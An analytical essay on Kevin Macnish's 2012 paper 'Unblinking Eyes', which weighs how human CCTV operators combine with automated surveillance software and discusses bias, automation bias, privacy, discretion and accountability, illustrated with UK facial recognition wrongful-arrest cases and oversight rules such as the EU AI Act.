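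The force had earlier planned to set the threshold at 0.6 or above to treat different groups equally, but the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from tests of another company's software. Macnish expected programmers to inherit errors from other people's data and models, and evidently users can too.

The replacement of police software by the Home Office, the British interior ministry, is a better example for Macnish. After tests found bias in the software that police used to search a national database of photographs, the ministry bought a new program. Independent tests showed that this program could run at settings with no significant variation between demographic groups. Replacing one program for every force is much faster than retraining everyone who searches the database. But the ministry still had to test the new program in operation, and in the meantime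 police reissued training and guidance to the people using the old software.

Macnish's claim was more plausible for software like Sochman and Hogg's, in which a programmer could find and change the setting for personal space. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a modern face recognition system typically has tens of millions of adjustable numbers, which it learns from so many photographs that its developers struggle even to know who is in them. The Federation concludes that developers can reduce bias but probably can't eliminate it in the near term, and that better rules for the software's users would be much easier to introduce. This nearly reverses Macnish's view, although making officers follow a rule is easier than ridding them of prejudice.

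Prejudice is easier to find in software than in human operators, because the same test can be repeated on different programs. The National Physical Laboratory had already used the same recordings to test another company's program, and could use them again on Corsight's next version. Nobody can repeat the shifts that Norris and Armstrong observed in 1995 with different operators.

### What later writers took from the paper

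Mittelstadt and colleagues cite *Unblinking Eyes* on bias, stigmatisation, self-fulfilling prophecies and proxies. A proxy is neutral-looking information that stands in for membership of a group, such as attendance at a religious building in one of Macnish's examples. Mittelstadt and colleagues also quote his remark that authors' values are "frozen into the code". Others have built on their review, including Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues in a later article on the ethics of algorithms.

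Macnish presents the idea in the quoted remark as one that several commentators had already noted, citing Philip Agre (1994), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star (2000) and David Lyon (2002). His own contribution was to work through how prejudice could be written into a particular surveillance system. He also argues that adding a computer can reduce prejudice, though someone who knows only the quotation might take the paper for a case against automation.

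The press noticed the paper soon after it appeared. Nextgov's *You are being watched* (2012) quotes Ross Andersen, who warned in *The Atlantic* that automated systems "make mistakes that humans don't" and said that British philosophers were starting to demand a justification for CCTV cameras. Nextgov then mentions Macnish's paper, slightly misquoting its title, and describes it as arguing for "a minimalist approach to surveillance". That is misleading, since the paper is mainly about who should watch the cameras and says little about how many there should be.

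Waelen (2023) also uses the title's phrase, writing in *Computer vision, surveillance, and social control* that computer vision creates "unblinking eyes" that see more than a human eye can. Macnish used it for something more limited, a computer that can watch footage without tiring but is much worse at interpreting it than the operator working beside it.

Waelen does not discuss Macnish's case for combining human operators with automation, but she raises a problem for his emphasis on efficacy. She asks what would be wrong with a surveillance system that never made a mistake. One of her worries is over-enforcement, in which the authorities punish every minor offence, such as jaywalking across an empty street. Macnish treats missed offenders as failures that a good system should reduce. If Waelen is right, people may have reason to want some offences to go unnoticed, even when the law is fair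 and the cameras treat everyone alike.

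## Keeping a human in the decision

Macnish's argument for partial automation runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer watches without tiring and can recognise simple actions, which are the jobs operators do worst.
2. Operators are better at working out what people intend, which is beyond the computer.
3. If the computer filters and the operator decides, each does the job it is better at.
4. So the two together work better than either alone.

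Macnish adds the condition that the computer must be capable of the filtering. His argument also depends on operators judging as carefully with a computer's help as without it. *Unblinking Eyes* contains no measurements of such a system, so its conclusion about combining computers and operators is an inference from the strengths and weaknesses of each.

The inference is weaker for missed offenders than for false alarms. Suppose the software flags 80% of offenders, and an operator who sees only the flagged cases correctly approves 90% of those. Together they catch 72%, fewer than the software would catch alone. They may still do much better than an overloaded operator with 100 screens, but this operator can improve on full automation only by clearing innocent people. To catch offenders the software missed, the operator must also be able to view footage it hasn't flagged.

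### Blinkered and unblinkered operators

Macnish calls operators "blinkered" if they see only the screens where the computer has found something suspicious. "Unblinkered" operators receive the computer's alerts but can still watch every screen. In the example above, an unblinkered operator who also spotted 30% of the offenders the software missed would raise the total from 72% to 78%.

| | Blinkered | Unblinkered |
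|---|---|---|
| Processing capacity | Operator can concentrate on intentions, but can't catch what the software misses | Operator can catch what the software misses, but repeats some of its work |
| Prejudice | Operator can wrongly approve or dismiss an alert, but can't choose targets | Operator can still choose targets |
| Privacy | Operator sees only what the software flags | Operator can watch anyone, much as in manual surveillance |
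| Distance | Little room for discretion or appeal | More room for both |

Macnish thinks blinkered operation would generally be better in a perfect world, mainly because it protects privacy and limits prejudice. But he recommends unblinkered operation for most systems in 2012, because their software recognised so few kinds of behaviour that a blinkered operator would have missed too many offenders.

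This is consistent with the paper's abstract, where Macnish prefers more automation to less within a partly automated system, provided the extra automation does not reduce efficacy. In 2012, more automation would have reduced efficacy. Macnish expected the balance to shift as software improved, and he allows for exceptions in both directions. For example, if a machine that sniffs luggage for explosives raises only a few false alarms a day, its operator can wait for alerts.

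Software has improved a great deal since then, but whether it now meets the proviso depends on how much it misses, which the French Olympic trial hardly measured. Staffing may also decide the question regardless of the ethics, because SNCF's few dozen operators could be free to look at any of its cameras and still never see most of them.

### When operator and software are both prejudiced

Macnish describes three ways in which an operator's prejudice can interact with the software's:

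- **Correction:** the operator notices that the software keeps treating a group unfairly, and reports it.
- **Convergence:** the operator has the same prejudice as the software, so nobody notices.
- **Override:** the operator ignores the software because of a prejudice of their own.

In Macnish's example of an override, set in Cleptopolis, the software shows a middle-aged man shoplifting. The operator believes that only teenagers steal, assumes the software has missed some innocent explanation, and lets the man go.

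A blinkered operator sees only the people the software has flagged, which limits the harm a prejudiced operator can do but also makes the software's errors harder to correct. Such an operator might notice that the software flags too many non-Western travellers who have left their bags with friends, but would never see the Western travellers whose abandoned bags it missed. Finding those missed cases takes an unblinkered operator or a separate test.

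### Complacency and false alarms

Partial automation also creates a problem that neither alternative has, because operators who trust the computer may stop checking it. Unblinkered operators may no longer notice threats the software has missed, and blinkered operators may approve every alert. Macnish calls this complacency, and later writers often call it automation bias.

To keep operators from relying too much on the software, Macnish proposes training, supervision and, in some cases, tolerating more false alarms. He suggests that operators may be less tempted to rely on it if they know that 60% of the cases they receive are false.

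The experiment Macnish cites on complacency gives this idea only limited support. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had people do two tasks by hand in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the instruments and sometimes failed. People were much worse at noticing its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures very efficiently in both conditions. Relieving operators of other work may therefore do more to keep them alert than a steady 60% rate of false alarms. The comparison is imperfect, because the system in the experiment missed faults rather than raising false alarms.

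False alarms can also lead people to ignore true ones. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995) interrupted people's work with alarms of differing reliability, and found that about nine in ten people roughly matched their response rate to the proportion of alarms that were real. If 40% of alerts were real, as in Macnish's figure, operators who did this would respond to only 40% of alerts. If they chose those alerts at random, they would miss 60% of the real cases. Camera operators should do better, because they can look at the picture first.

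Evidence from air traffic control is more encouraging. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied real alerts warning American controllers that aircraft might get too close. Nearly half were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore more of the true ones. Controllers follow the aircraft on their own displays whether or not there is an alert, so they resemble unblinkered operators. Macnish's proposal may work better for operators who have such an independent view.

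Few camera systems need extra false alarms. In the French trial, SNCF's alerts for abandoned objects were already wrong slightly more often than Macnish suggests they should be, and officers at the Cannes film festival left nearly a third of their alarms unhandled.

### Privacy

In Macnish's example about privacy, a camera operator named John sees his former girlfriend, Jessica, enter a shop that sells lingerie and adult toys. If he had been standing in the street, she could have noticed him and come back another day. But she doesn't know he is watching through a camera, so he learns something she would rather he didn't know. Clive Norris suggested to Macnish by email that the authorities could post photographs of the operators' faces in the areas they watch.

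Software that looks for suspicious behaviour isn't designed to follow Jessica in particular. It might still record her, and somebody might see the recording later, but Macnish thinks her privacy is at less risk than with John at the controls. A blinkered operator would see her only in connection with something the software had flagged, but an unblinkered one could follow her all afternoon, and might feel freer to do so if the software was looking out for real threats.

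This argument assumes that Jessica loses privacy only when somebody sees her. Others define privacy as control over information. Alan Westin's well-known 1967 definition is that people should be able to decide when, how and to what extent others learn about them. On this view, Jessica loses privacy as soon as the camera records her, because somebody else now decides who may see the recording. Replacing John with a computer does not restore her control.

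Macnish rejected the control view in a 2018 article. Suppose someone leaves a diary in a café and returns to find a stranger holding it, unopened. The owner lost control of the diary for a while, but Macnish argues that they lost no privacy because nobody read it. This is persuasive about the word "privacy", but stored images are still a risk because even if nobody looks at a recording today, someone may search it years later for a purpose Jessica never imagined.

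### Distance

Macnish finds the separation between watcher and watched harder to judge. Operators are in no danger from a violent person they see on a screen, so they have time to reflect and ask for advice. But they often can't hear what people are saying, and they may deliberate for too long. An operator who falsely believes that Asian people are more likely to commit crimes may never meet anyone who would challenge that belief.

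Automation increases the distance by leaving less room for discretion. Macnish's example is the Oyster card, used to pay for travel on the London Underground. If getting a card requires a credit card, and getting a credit card requires an address, a homeless person may be unable to travel. A member of staff could listen to an explanation and make an exception, but an automatic gate can't. If an operator was watching through a camera, the person might even appeal to the camera to be let in. A blinkered operator would not see the appeal unless the software flagged it, so the person might have to behave suspiciously to get attention.

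Less discretion also means fewer prejudiced decisions. Macnish reasons that if the good and bad effects of distance cancel out, blinkered operation is preferable because it better protects privacy. He says his conclusions are not hard and fast, but he gives little reason to think the effects do cancel out.

Reducing operators' discretion helps some people and harms others. A teenager whom a prejudiced operator would have followed is better off, but the homeless traveller is worse off, and the teenager's gain does nothing for the traveller. The balance also depends on what the system controls. Losing the chance to explain matters little if an alert only makes an operator glance at a screen, but much more if it keeps a gate shut. A help button connected to a member of staff would restore some discretion without letting operators choose whom to watch, so the system could still protect the teenager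 while doing less harm to the traveller.

### Who answers for a mistake

*Unblinking Eyes* has no theory of accountability. Macnish proposes supervision, training, code that programmers can correct, and a person who decides in real time. These measures may prevent mistakes, but he does not say who should answer for a wrong decision. It could be the operator who approved it, the organisation that chose the system, or the company that made the system.

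Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton in January 2026 for a £3,000 burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. Thames Valley Police had used software to compare CCTV footage of the burglar with custody photographs, and it had matched the burglar with Choudhury. Police held him for almost 10 hours. He says the officers who came to interview him told him they already knew, from comparing the pictures, that he wasn't the suspect.

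The police were searching old footage rather than watching live cameras, but software did the filtering and people decided what to do, as Macnish recommends. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, an operator verifies the matches in such searches and passes them to investigators. Nobody had to decide within seconds, as an operator watching live cameras might.

In *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, Choudhury's solicitor, Iain Gould (2026), lists the warning signs he thinks the police ignored: Choudhury lived far from the crime, had no convictions, and looked clearly different from the burglar, and his photograph was more than four years old. Gould is arguing his client's case, but officers could have checked the address and criminal record without judging a face.

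Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but denied that it was unlawful, on the grounds that investigators had made their own visual assessment. So the force named the software as a possible cause of the mistake while relying on the human check to defend the arrest. An officer added that there was no need to raise the case for wider organisational learning because the use of facial recognition was already under review, but supervision and training can't correct mistakes that nobody passes on.

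Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*, reports that police forces knew lower match thresholds in facial recognition software produced more biased results, but lobbied to keep using them to get more possible matches. The forces argued that the risk was small because people would make the final decision. Macnish's advice to accept more false alarms early on also depends on a person checking the results.

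The case also supports concerns about control over stored information. Police had Choudhury's photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without charge but kept the picture.

Choudhury is seeking damages from Thames Valley Police for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. In a similar Kentucky case, the claim is against an individual detective. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge considered an uncorroborated AI match insufficient grounds for arrest and refused the detective immunity at this stage. Courts may eventually decide who pays in each case, but Macnish's paper gives no guidance on whether the individual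 or the institution should pay.

### How well human checks work

A failure similar to Choudhury's arrest led South Wales Police to pay damages to a man who had appeared 32nd in a list of possible matches, Wilding reports. According to One Pump Court's *Mirren settles unlawful arrest claim against the Chief Constable*, a facial recognition operator picked the man out and police held him for about 13 hours. His solicitor saw at once that the picture showed someone else.

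Such cases come to light because somebody complains or sues, so they don't show how often human checks fail. A police inspectorate report from November 2026 gives a broader picture. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action.

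Human checks on live facial recognition have problems too. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed six Metropolitan Police trials for a 2019 report and analysed 42 matches. Operators rejected 16 of these as not credible. Officers tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 they stopped, 14 (64%) were the wrong person. This is a small sample from older software, but it counts against the idea that frequent false alarms are enough to make operators careful.

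By Macnish's reasoning, operators are more likely to become complacent if they never see the software make a mistake. That may be the problem with newer software, since the company's figures for recent deployments in Essex show no false matches.

A person misidentified by a lawful system can still have a claim for damages. CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* reports that the court ruled for the police in April 2026. One of the claimants was Shaun Thompson, whom officers had stopped after the software mistook him for his brother. Big Brother Watch, whose director brought the case with him, says the police paid Thompson to settle his separate claim for damages.

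In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and policy documents from around the world. He defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision, which is the role Macnish gives the operator. Green concludes from the research that people can't reliably do what these policies require. He argues that the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and software companies shift blame to the operators.

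Green does not want to leave decisions to algorithms alone. He proposes that an agency first justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. An agency that relied only on Macnish's argument would fail the first step, because he gives no measurements of how operators and software perform together.

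Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes staying aware of automation bias and being able to override the system. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this confirmation requirement for the police if it would be disproportionate. These rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators have since moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

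A second check helps only if it is independent. The British procedure already involves an operator and an investigator, but an investigator who assumes the operator checked properly may add very little.

In November 2026 the British government announced plans that place more responsibility on police forces. The plans, set out in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), include a legal code of practice, independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. This is closer to Green's institutional approach, but the announcement describes tests of the software and no tests of the officers who check its results.

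### Macnish's later view

Macnish is now less confident that a human operator will provide real judgement. He became head of ethics and sustainability consulting at the British arm of Sopra Steria, a technology company. In an article for the company, *Unlocking the power of computer vision*, he imagines a man standing outside a nail bar, who might be a stalker or might be waiting for his daughter. The software can't detect his intentions, so its designers might define loitering as staying within a two-metre radius for five minutes. The security guard then receives an alert for "loitering", a word that suggests more than the software has measured.

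The guard may then trust the alert because of automation bias. Macnish compares this with pilots in the 1970s who believed an instrument indicating an engine fire even though they could see there wasn't one. He also warns that some systems, such as those that detect fraud, now process too much information for anyone to make a meaningful decision before the system acts. Organisations may increasingly use a "human on the loop", who can review decisions but whose consent isn't needed. Under his 2012 definitions, this would be full automation.

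Macnish concludes that automation bias and speed "effectively remove human judgement from the equation". In 2012 he thought training, supervision and some extra false alarms could control complacency. He now also calls for diverse, expert governance, with people senior enough to make its conclusions binding. He cites as a success his employer's AI governance board, which reviews all the company's uses of AI. He does not explain what the board would owe to someone harmed by a system it had approved.
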